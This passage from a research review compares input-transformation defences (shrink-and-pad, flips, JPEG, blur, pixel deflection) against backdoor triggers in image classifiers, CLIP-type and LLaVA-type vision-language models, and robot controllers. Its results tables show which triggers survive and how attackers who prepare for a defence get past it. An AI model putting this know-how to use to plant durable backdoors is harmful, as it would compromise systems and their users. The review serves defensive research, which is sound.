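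A trigger can also survive because it is meaningful. Transformation defences rely on objects tolerating small changes better than triggers do, so they don't help when the trigger is itself an object. *Inject Once Survive Later* (2026) planted a backdoor in a robot-control model with a physical object as the trigger. Heavy JPEG compression and added noise left ASR at 87% or more, while the robot still completed 91% to 95% of its normal tasks. Abbasi and colleagues say more generally that defences looking for local or low-level anomalies often fail against meaningful triggers. The GCB attack of Xu and colleagues also uses a meaningful trigger, which imitates a natural variation between photographs.

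### Triggers that were already in the training data

The attack in *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) also changes only the labels of the training images. The attacker looks for a pattern that many clean photographs happen to share and relabels the photographs that have it. To use the backdoor, the attacker inserts the pattern into another picture. The pattern is a small patch in the bottom right corner in one version and the lowest frequencies of the whole image in the other.

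They tested both on an ImageNet ResNet-50, with blur windows of three to nine pixels and JPEG at quality 70 down to 10. The frequency version had an ASR of 100% throughout, and the patch version never fell below 99.35%. In the same tests, the ASR of a universal adversarial perturbation fell from 82.9% to 25.9% under the mildest blur and to 0.2% under the harshest JPEG setting.

The frequency result is expected, because low-pass operations keep the part of the image that holds this trigger. The patch result is less obvious, but a patch that many photographs share is probably plain, such as a stretch of sky or dark background, and so has little fine detail to lose. Lee and colleagues don't report clean accuracy after these changes, though it must have fallen at quality 10.

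They also don't report results for a flip, a shift or a shrink. The patch always sits in the same corner, so moving it might work where blurring doesn't. But if the shared patch were a plain black corner, ShrinkPad's padding would supply the trigger.

In Chen and colleagues' tests, most backdoors did not carry over to a copy of the classifier trained on clean images. Lee and colleagues, who mainly study copying, found the same for BadNets, Blended, Refool and WaNet, whose ASR in the copies was below 1%. The remedy is weaker against their own label-only backdoors, which kept an ASR of 94.8% to 99.0% because clean images already contain the pattern and the copy learns the original classifier's response to it.

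### Stopping the attack without recovering the label

Ahlers and colleagues measured how often ShrinkPad restores the true label, which is a harder test than whether it lowers ASR. They compared it with their own defence, FIRE, which estimates how a trigger shifts the network's internal features and subtracts that shift. FIRE needs access to those features, a set of clean images (100 in these tests) and a separate detector that flags suspicious inputs. Its estimate improves as the detector flags more images.

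The table gives poisoned accuracy in percent under ShrinkPad, then under FIRE by the tenth triggered image. The networks are 18- or 34-layer PreActResNets. Blind is an attack that plants the backdoor through the training code.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, 18 layers | GTSRB, 18 layers | CIFAR-10, 34 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 67.4 / 86.2 | 27.1 / 87.0 | 64.2 / 88.7 |
| Blended | 33.8 / 64.0 | 4.1 / 61.9 | 37.6 / 61.8 |
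| Blind | 26.9 / 69.8 | 33.7 / 49.0 | 48.6 / 78.4 |
| BppAttack | 75.9 / 78.2 | 28.2 / 82.7 | 65.5 / 71.1 |
| FTrojan | 78.9 / 67.7 | 91.7 / 76.4 | 78.1 / 82.9 |
| Input-aware | 62.4 / 72.1 | 58.5 / 61.9 | 59.4 / 71.3 |
| WaNet | 65.6 / 71.4 | 41.7 / 42.3 | 49.7 / 50.8 |

ShrinkPad beat FIRE twice, both times on FTrojan. Ahlers and colleagues suggest that FTrojan is very sensitive to resizing, which makes sense because its trigger is made of particular frequency components. Shrinking a 32-pixel image to 28 pixels raises the frequency of every wave in it by a seventh, so the trigger's components are no longer at the frequencies the network learned.

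For the first triggered image, before FIRE has anything to learn from, ShrinkPad had higher poisoned accuracy than FIRE in 17 of the 21 cases. It also beat the diffusion-based ZIP in 17 of 21. ShrinkPad took 3 to 5 milliseconds per image, compared with 12 to 26 for FIRE and about 1,400 for ZIP.

A low figure in this table doesn't show that the trigger survived, because Ahlers and colleagues don't give ASR under ShrinkPad. With Blended on CIFAR-10, about as few true labels were recovered here as in Yu and colleagues' test, where the backdoor had almost stopped working. The Blind network on GTSRB had failed to train properly, and ShrinkPad lowered its poisoned accuracy from 41.2% to 33.7%.

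### An attacker who trains for the transformation

Li and colleagues adapted all three of their attacks to the defence by randomly flipping the training images, shrinking them by up to four pixels and padding them. They transformed the clean images too, because otherwise the network might have learned the black frame as a trigger, and ShrinkPad would then have activated the backdoor.

The table gives the ASR of these prepared attacks in percent.

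| Defence | BadNets, VGG-19 | BadNets, ResNet-34 | Blended, VGG-19 | Blended, ResNet-34 | Label-consistent, VGG-19 | Label-consistent, ResNet-34 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 99.9 | 100 | 86.0 | 96.4 |
| Flip | 100 | 100 | 99.9 | 100 | 86.3 | 97.3 |
| ShrinkPad-2 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 97.2 | 97.4 |
| ShrinkPad-4 | 100 | 100 | 98.7 | 99.5 | 90.9 | 98.7 |

ShrinkPad-4 cut the attack success rate (ASR) to below 5% for every attack that did not plan for the transformation, but the lowest ASR it achieved against the versions that did was 90.9%. For the label-consistent attack on VGG-19, the defence raised ASR from 86.0% to as much as 97.2%. This is probably because the network had mostly seen shrunken triggers during training, so shrunken test images resembled its training data more closely than untouched ones did.

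The defense worked again only when it shrank the image by more than the four pixels the attacker had prepared for, and ASR then dropped steeply. Attackers who prepared for less than four pixels did worse against ShrinkPad-4, and the less they had prepared for, the worse they did. Chen and colleagues independently found that ShrinkPad lowered the ASR of PhysicalBA, their name for the prepared BadNets. This is consistent with the other results, since they may well have shrunk the images by more than the attack allowed for.

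The outcome therefore depends on which side covers the wider range, and the defender loses more by widening it. When Li and colleagues raised the attacker's maximum shrink beyond four pixels, the prepared BadNets and Blended attacks still succeeded about 100% of the time. A defender who shrinks images further eventually loses clean accuracy, and the attacker can guess roughly when that happens.

### What preparation costs the attacker

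The label-consistent attack, which poisons few images, had a lower ASR without a defence as the maximum shrink grew. Its ASR under ShrinkPad-4 fell once the maximum shrink exceeded four pixels.

Jiang and colleagues say transformation-trained attacks need a much higher poisoning rate (25% for Li and colleagues, against 5% or less for the colour shift) and fail against changes the attacker didn't consider. The 25% figure doesn't show that preparing for transformations requires a higher rate, because Li and colleagues also used 25% for ordinary BadNets. The label-consistent attack poisoned only 2.5% of the training set and still reached 90.9% and 98.7% under ShrinkPad-4. None of these studies tested preparation by an attacker with only 20 images, like the one behind the checkerboard backdoor, for whom it would probably be hardest.

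Evidence is mixed on whether training a trigger to survive one change also helps it survive others. *PASTA* (2026) tested patch triggers on vision transformers, which cut an image into tiles and process them together. When the attacker had trained with the trigger in one place, a 5×5 Gaussian filter reduced the average attack success rate (ASR) to 22.9% on CIFAR-10. Training with the trigger in ten random places raised that to 71.8%, even though the training did not include blurring. On larger images from an ImageNet subset, the same training hardly helped, and ASR was 3.9%.

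Attackers do much better when they prepare for the exact operation the defender uses. *Cross-Modal Backdoor Attack on Connector-based Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) covers a system that combines images and text, where the attacker computes the triggering image after training. JPEG at every tested quality, and blur with σ of 1 or more, reduced ASR to 0%. When the attacker accounted for the defender's operation while computing the image, ASR recovered to 82.5–93.0% for JPEG and at least 97% for blur.

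An attacker can even exploit a defender's resizing step. Abbasi and colleagues mention image-scaling attacks, which hide a trigger so that it appears only after the image is shrunk. These attacks depend on resizing routines that skip many of the original pixels, so they threaten a system that shrinks a large photograph to 224 pixels far more than one that shrinks a small image by four pixels.

### Printed photographs

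Li and colleagues printed some triggered CIFAR-10 test images and photographed them from near and far. They also photographed triggered pictures unlike anything in the training set. The network with the prepared BadNets backdoor labelled every photograph "deer", while the network with ordinary BadNets labelled every one correctly.

The test is small and has no reported counts or success rates, but it suggests a problem for the defence. An attacker who wants a sticker to work on a real sign already has to train for the variation that a camera introduces. The resulting attack is therefore likely to survive a small shrink too, even if the attacker didn't plan for ShrinkPad.

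### Do these defences stop only careless attackers?

There is good reason to think attackers will plan for the transformation. An attacker who runs the training can prepare for flips and shrinks with almost no extra effort, and needs to know only a limit that the defender's settings are unlikely to exceed. Li and colleagues published the defence in 2020 and put it in a public toolbox, so it is an obvious one to prepare for. An attacker who uses a colour shift or an object as the trigger doesn't have to prepare.

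The case for the defence is that it makes the attacker's job harder. Li and colleagues argue in their shorter 2021 paper that an adaptive attack is easy once the transformations are known, but that attackers usually know nothing about how the user processes images. A wrong guess can badly weaken the attack, as the drop beyond four pixels shows, and an attacker who can poison only a few images may not be able to prepare for every possible transformation.

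The evidence favours the sceptics when the attacker controls training. Random settings don't help much, because ShrinkPad places the image at random and prepared BadNets still scored 100%. Keeping the settings secret helps only if they fall outside the range the attacker covered, and the defender can go only so far outside that range without losing clean accuracy. The argument that preparing for the transformation has a downside for the attacker is stronger against someone who only contributes images to a dataset, but it rests on one attack losing some of its success.

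Combining a geometric transformation with compression might stop an attacker who prepared for only one of them, but it would probably not stop a bold logo with thick strokes that was trained in many positions and sizes. Xue and colleagues' logo survived JPEG with no preparation, and Li and colleagues' prepared patches survived shrinking. None of these studies tested such a logo against both transformations.

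## Do the results carry over to vision-language models?

A vision-language model links pictures to text. CLIP, the best-known design, has two networks, an image encoder and a text encoder. They turn a picture and a sentence into lists of numbers (embeddings) that are similar when the two match. To classify an image x, the user writes one sentence per label, such as "a histopathology image of a tumour", and takes the label whose sentence matches best:

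label = argmaxᵢ sim(f_I(x), f_T(tᵢ))

Here f_I and f_T are the image and text encoders, tᵢ is the sentence for label i, and sim compares the directions of the two embeddings. In models that answer questions or write captions, the image encoder's output instead goes through a small network, called a connector or adapter, to a language model. Some recent robot controllers work the same way but produce movements.

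Vision-language models take larger images than the CIFAR-10 classifiers, usually 224 or 336 pixels wide, and their encoders are pretrained on a huge, varied set of images. Retraining an encoder or a language model takes a lot of compute, so attackers often leave both alone and put the backdoor in the prompt, the connector or a few fine-tuned weights.

Some vision-language systems already resize and crop every image. In *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP* (2026), preprocessing resizes images to 256×256 and keeps the central 224×224. The crop removes 16 pixels from every side, or 23% of the area, so it would cut off a small patch stamped in the corner beforehand. But the crop is the same every time, so an attacker only has to place the trigger further in for it to look the same in training and in use.

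### Medical classifiers with a poisoned prompt

In *BAPLE++*, Khan, Nawaz and colleagues (2026) tested four transformations on CLIP-type models for medical images. MedCLIP and BioMedCLIP classified chest X-rays from three datasets (COVID, RSNA18 and MIMIC), while PLIP and QuiltNet classified microscope images of tissue from three others (Kather, PanNuke and DigestPath).

An attacker plants the backdoor through prompt learning, in which a user tunes a few numerical tokens placed before each class name instead of writing the sentences by hand. The tuning here uses 32 labelled images per class and leaves both encoders unchanged. The attacker can offer to do the tuning or publish a ready-made prompt. The trigger combines noise of at most eight grey levels, computed together with the prompt, and a fixed 24×24 patch at the bottom left of the image.

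The transformations were Gaussian blur, JPEG compression at quality 30, feature squeezing (apparently a 3×3 median filter) and pixel deflection, which replaces random pixels with nearby ones and then smooths the result. The table gives clean accuracy, then ASR, as percentages averaged over each model's three datasets. Khan and colleagues call ASR "backdoor accuracy" but define it the same way. DePLe is their own defence.

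| Defence | MedCLIP | BioMedCLIP | PLIP | QuiltNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 / 99.4 | 61.5 / 99.8 | 87.1 / 97.1 | 86.9 / 89.3 |
| Gaussian blur | 63.0 / 55.8 | 59.1 / 82.3 | 85.9 / 80.4 | 86.7 / 69.6 |
| JPEG, quality 30 | 61.5 / 50.5 | 54.7 / 83.8 | 80.7 / 72.4 | 80.6 / 58.1 |
| Feature squeezing | 61.8 / 58.9 | 61.6 / 96.7 | 85.6 / 89.1 | 85.9 / 79.2 |
| Pixel deflection | 44.3 / 47.7 | 37.4 / 54.0 | 46.9 / 79.7 | 59.8 / 75.0 |
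| DePLe | 67.3 / 19.2 | 59.0 / 42.6 | 89.6 / 34.9 | 91.2 / 61.5 |

Blur lowered clean accuracy by at most 2.4 points on average, far less than on CIFAR-10, but most triggers still worked. Pixel deflection lowered clean accuracy by 19 to 40 points. Its best result was an ASR of 31.8% for MedCLIP on RSNA18, where clean accuracy fell from 61.0% to 34.3%. Random guessing on this three-class task would give about the same ASR and clean accuracy. For QuiltNet on DigestPath, pixel deflection raised ASR from 82.0% to 99.1%.

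Khan and colleagues conclude that the effectiveness of such transformations is "strongly model and dataset dependent". On DigestPath, for example, JPEG compression raised QuiltNet's clean accuracy from 90.3% to 92.0% and lowered ASR to 60.2%. With PLIP on the same images, clean accuracy fell from 90.2% to 74.9% and ASR was still 87.4%.

The patch may explain much of the difference between models. Khan and colleagues list earlier results for prompt learning with a BadNets patch and no noise. That attack's ASR averaged 97% on BioMedCLIP, 66% on PLIP, 48% on QuiltNet and 39% on MedCLIP. After blur, JPEG or feature squeezing, the ASR of the combined patch-and-noise trigger ranks the four models in the same order. These operations probably remove most of the faint noise and leave the patch, so the remaining ASR depends on how strongly each model responds to a patch alone. This explanation rests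 on four averages, and the patch in the earlier tests may have been different.

None of the four operations moves the patch. A flip would be an obvious operation to try on tissue images, which have no natural left and right, but not on chest X-rays, where the heart normally lies towards one side.

DePLe repairs the prompt instead of the image. It tunes a new prompt on a small clean set while pushing it away from the infected one. DePLe had the lowest ASR in nine of the twelve model-dataset combinations and raised average clean accuracy for three of the four models. The user needs labelled images and control of the prompt, so customers of a hosted service can't use it.

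### Flipping and shrinking in front of a question-answering model

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of Li and colleagues' geometric defence on a large model, in *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models*. They backdoored LLaVA-1.5, which joins a CLIP image encoder to a language model with seven billion parameters, by fine-tuning only the adapter on 3,000 examples. Half of these examples carried a trigger, and in those the attacker's fixed phrase replaced the correct answer or was inserted into it. They tested on question answering (VQAv2 and OKVQA) and captioning (COCO and Flickr8k).

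The geometric defence mirrored the image, shrank it and padded it around the centre, then rotated it by a random angle of up to 126° either way. This transformation is much harsher than ShrinkPad-4. The table gives ASR in percent, averaged over the four datasets, and includes the diffusion-based defence ZIP for comparison. ISSBA hides a different, nearly invisible pattern in each image. TrojVLM and VLOOD are attacks designed for vision-language models, and they use patch triggers here.

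| Attack | None | Blur | Flip, shrink, rotate | ZIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.7 | 95.4 | 67.5 | 64.5 |
| Blended | 99.4 | 97.7 | 92.1 | 85.2 |
| ISSBA | 97.1 | 95.6 | 54.8 | 59.1 |
| WaNet | 99.2 | 99.1 | 67.1 | 4.7 |
| TrojVLM | 98.7 | 97.7 | 74.1 | 81.2 |
| VLOOD | 99.7 | 97.4 | 71.5 | 85.5 |

On CIFAR-10, a flip alone reduced the BadNets patch's attack success rate to about 1%. On vision-language models, the rate averaged 67.5% after a flip, a shrink and a rotation, ranging from 31.3% on COCO to 85.6% on OKVQA.

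The blur result is weaker evidence than it seems, because Zhang and colleagues blurred the image heavily but then mixed 30% of the original back in, so every trigger kept at least about 30% of its contrast. Yang and colleagues' one-pixel checkerboard still worked perfectly with a third of its height left. A full blur might have worked better against fine triggers while reducing clean performance more.

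The geometric defence also did damage that the CIFAR-10 tests didn't reveal. On VQAv2, it lowered the score on clean questions from 62.9 to 56.5 for the BadNets model, from 65.5 to 9.4 for the ISSBA model, and from 68.1 to 12.2 for the WaNet model. Zhang and colleagues looked into such collapses and found that the backdoored models often gave the attacker's phrase for clean images. The transformation had probably made ordinary images similar enough to the trigger to activate the backdoor.

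Zhang and colleagues argue that these backdoors depend on attention, the mechanism by which the language model weighs different parts of its input. A triggered image draws attention away from the question. When they spread the attention evenly over the image, the backdoor stopped working, even though the trigger's pixels were still intact. In their comparison, the geometric defence reduced ASR much more on a CLIP model trained from scratch on poisoned data than on LLaVA.

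Their evidence shows that the attack needs this shift in attention, but it doesn't show that changing pixels is useless, since ZIP cut WaNet's ASR to 7% or less on every dataset. The frozen encoder is another possible explanation. A small classifier trained from scratch learns the trigger and its position together. LLaVA's adapter receives features from an encoder that already handles objects in many positions and sizes, so the features may stay much the same when the patch moves. The high poisoning rate probably helps too. Neither explanation has been tested directly.

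Results also vary with the model. With ZIP applied, BadNets had an ASR of 28.3% on InstructBLIP and 98.1% on Qwen2-VL. Even when the ASR fell, the answers were rarely useful. Zhang and colleagues report that pixel-level defences typically reduce the quality of answers to triggered images to nearly zero.

### A poisoned connector and a computed image

Compression did far better in *Cross-Modal Backdoor Attack on Connector-based Multimodal Large Language Models*, but against a different kind of trigger. The attacker poisons the connector with one example and 49 variations of it, so that inputs in a small region of its input space produce a chosen answer. The attacker then computes a faint change to an ordinary picture, up to 32 grey levels per pixel, that moves the encoder's output into that region.

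The tests used PandaGPT, which accepts images, audio and text. They measured utility with the SPICE score, which reflects whether a caption names the right objects and relations. Without a defence, the SPICE score was 0.185 and ASR was about 99%.

| Transformation | Setting | Utility | ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | Quality 75 | 0.179 | 0.0 |
| JPEG | Quality 50 | 0.182 | 0.0 |
| JPEG | Quality 30 | 0.180 | 0.0 |
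| Gaussian blur | σ = 0.5 | 0.179 | 29.5 |
| Gaussian blur | σ = 1.0 | 0.174 | 0.0 |
| Gaussian blur | σ = 1.5 | 0.170 | 0.0 |
| Fewer colour levels | 6 bits | 0.178 | 98.9 |
| Fewer colour levels | 5 bits | 0.180 | 82.0 |
| Fewer colour levels | 4 bits | 0.181 | 0.0 |

The trigger behaves like an adversarial perturbation, which slight smoothing often disrupts. The same kind of perturbation produced the attacker's answer 81.5% of the time with images even when it was computed against a clean connector. The zeros in the table are therefore better evidence about computed perturbations than about patches or logos. The study also planted BadNets, Blended and WaNet backdoors in the connector, but didn't report results for them under JPEG or blur.

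Even when a transformation blocks an image trigger, the connector remains compromised, and the attacker can still reach the malicious region with audio or text, which image compression does not affect. The connector is also hard to repair. After 20 epochs of fine-tuning it on clean data, the attack success rate was still 81.0% for images and above 99% for audio and text. Pruning 30% of the connector left the rate at 96.2% or higher. Pruning 40% reduced it to 4.0% for images and 25.0% for text, but lowered utility by 0.020, more than any transformation in the table.

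An attacker who planned for the transformation bypassed colour-level reduction as easily as JPEG compression and blur, with an attack success rate (ASR) of about 99% at every setting.

### Objects in front of a robot

In *Inject Once Survive Later*, the trigger is a real blue mug in the scene, and the attacker wants the robot to fail. The study planted the backdoor in the parts of the model that change least when a user fine-tunes it, and tested it after such fine-tuning. ASR therefore doesn't count a target label. It measures lost success at tasks:

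ASR = (1 − S_t / C_t) × (S / C), with a maximum of 100%

S and S_t are the backdoored model's success rates without and with the trigger, and C and C_t are the same rates for a clean model. On one set of tasks, the backdoored robot succeeded 95.6% of the time without the mug and 2.0% with it, while the clean robot succeeded 96.9% and 96.2% of the time. These rates give an ASR of 96.6%.

| Change to the camera image | Clean task success (%) | ASR (%) |
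|---|---|---|
| None | 95.0 | 95.3 |
| JPEG, quality 40 | 91.5 | 89.4 |
| JPEG, quality 20 | 90.8 | 87.5 |
| Noise, 0.04 | 91.9 | 95.5 |
| Noise, 0.08 | 91.5 | 91.5 |

The trigger probably weakened even less than the table suggests. The ASR formula multiplies by S / C, so ASR falls automatically when the robot does worse at its normal tasks. If the clean model's rates stay fixed, this factor accounts for about half of the ASR drop at quality 20.

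Noise of 0.08, on a scale from 0 to 1, is about 20 grey levels. Li and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifier lost more than half its accuracy at this noise level, while the robot lost only 3.5 points. A model like the robot's can tolerate much stronger noise or compression, but this gives its users little protection.

A mug is too large and plain for JPEG or noise to erase. The robot also has to recognise mugs, bowls and bottles to do its work, so a transformation that hid the mug would probably hide those objects too. The study attributes the mug's survival to such "robust semantic features". It also cites the stable parameters that hold the backdoor, but these explain only why the backdoor survives fine-tuning.

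However, the trigger may not need to be meaningful. *BadVLA* (2025), an earlier attack on the same kind of model, used a block of pixels, a red mug and a red stick as triggers. Average ASR was 97.7% at JPEG quality 20, compared with 98.8% without compression, and the robot still completed 95.2% of its normal tasks. The success rates without compression match those for the pixel block, so the compressed trigger was probably the block. Its survival would fit the results from small classifiers, where bold blocks also survive JPEG. Neither robot study blurred, shifted or shrank the camera image.

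### Where the evidence is thin

JPEG and blur work roughly as they do on small classifiers, stopping faint computed triggers but not bold ones. The geometric result carries over less well, but the evidence is one study of one model, with half the fine-tuning examples poisoned. That study applied flip, shrink and rotation together, so we can't tell what each contributes. None of these studies tested a flip or a shrink on its own, or compared several shrink sizes, as Li and colleagues did on CIFAR-10.

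Evidence on whether JPEG compression disables triggers in backdoored image encoders is mostly indirect. *BackdoorIDS* (2026) tests how compression affects its detector for triggered images. For an encoder with the BadEncoder backdoor, the detector missed slightly more triggered images at quality 20, but ASR didn't rise, which suggests that some triggers had stopped working. For a CLIP encoder with 224×224 inputs, detection failed completely below quality 40. The paper attributes this to high-resolution images losing more features to compression than small ones, though JPEG's fixed 8×8 blocks would suggest the opposite. The detector's failure also doesn't show whether the trigger still worked.

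Published attacks on CLIP may also be weaker in practice than they look. *Privacy-Shielded Image Compression* (2025) points out that these attacks assume pristine images, although pictures are usually compressed before they reach a model. A computed trigger as fragile as the one in the connector study would fail on a platform that recompresses uploads, even if the recompression isn't meant as a defense.
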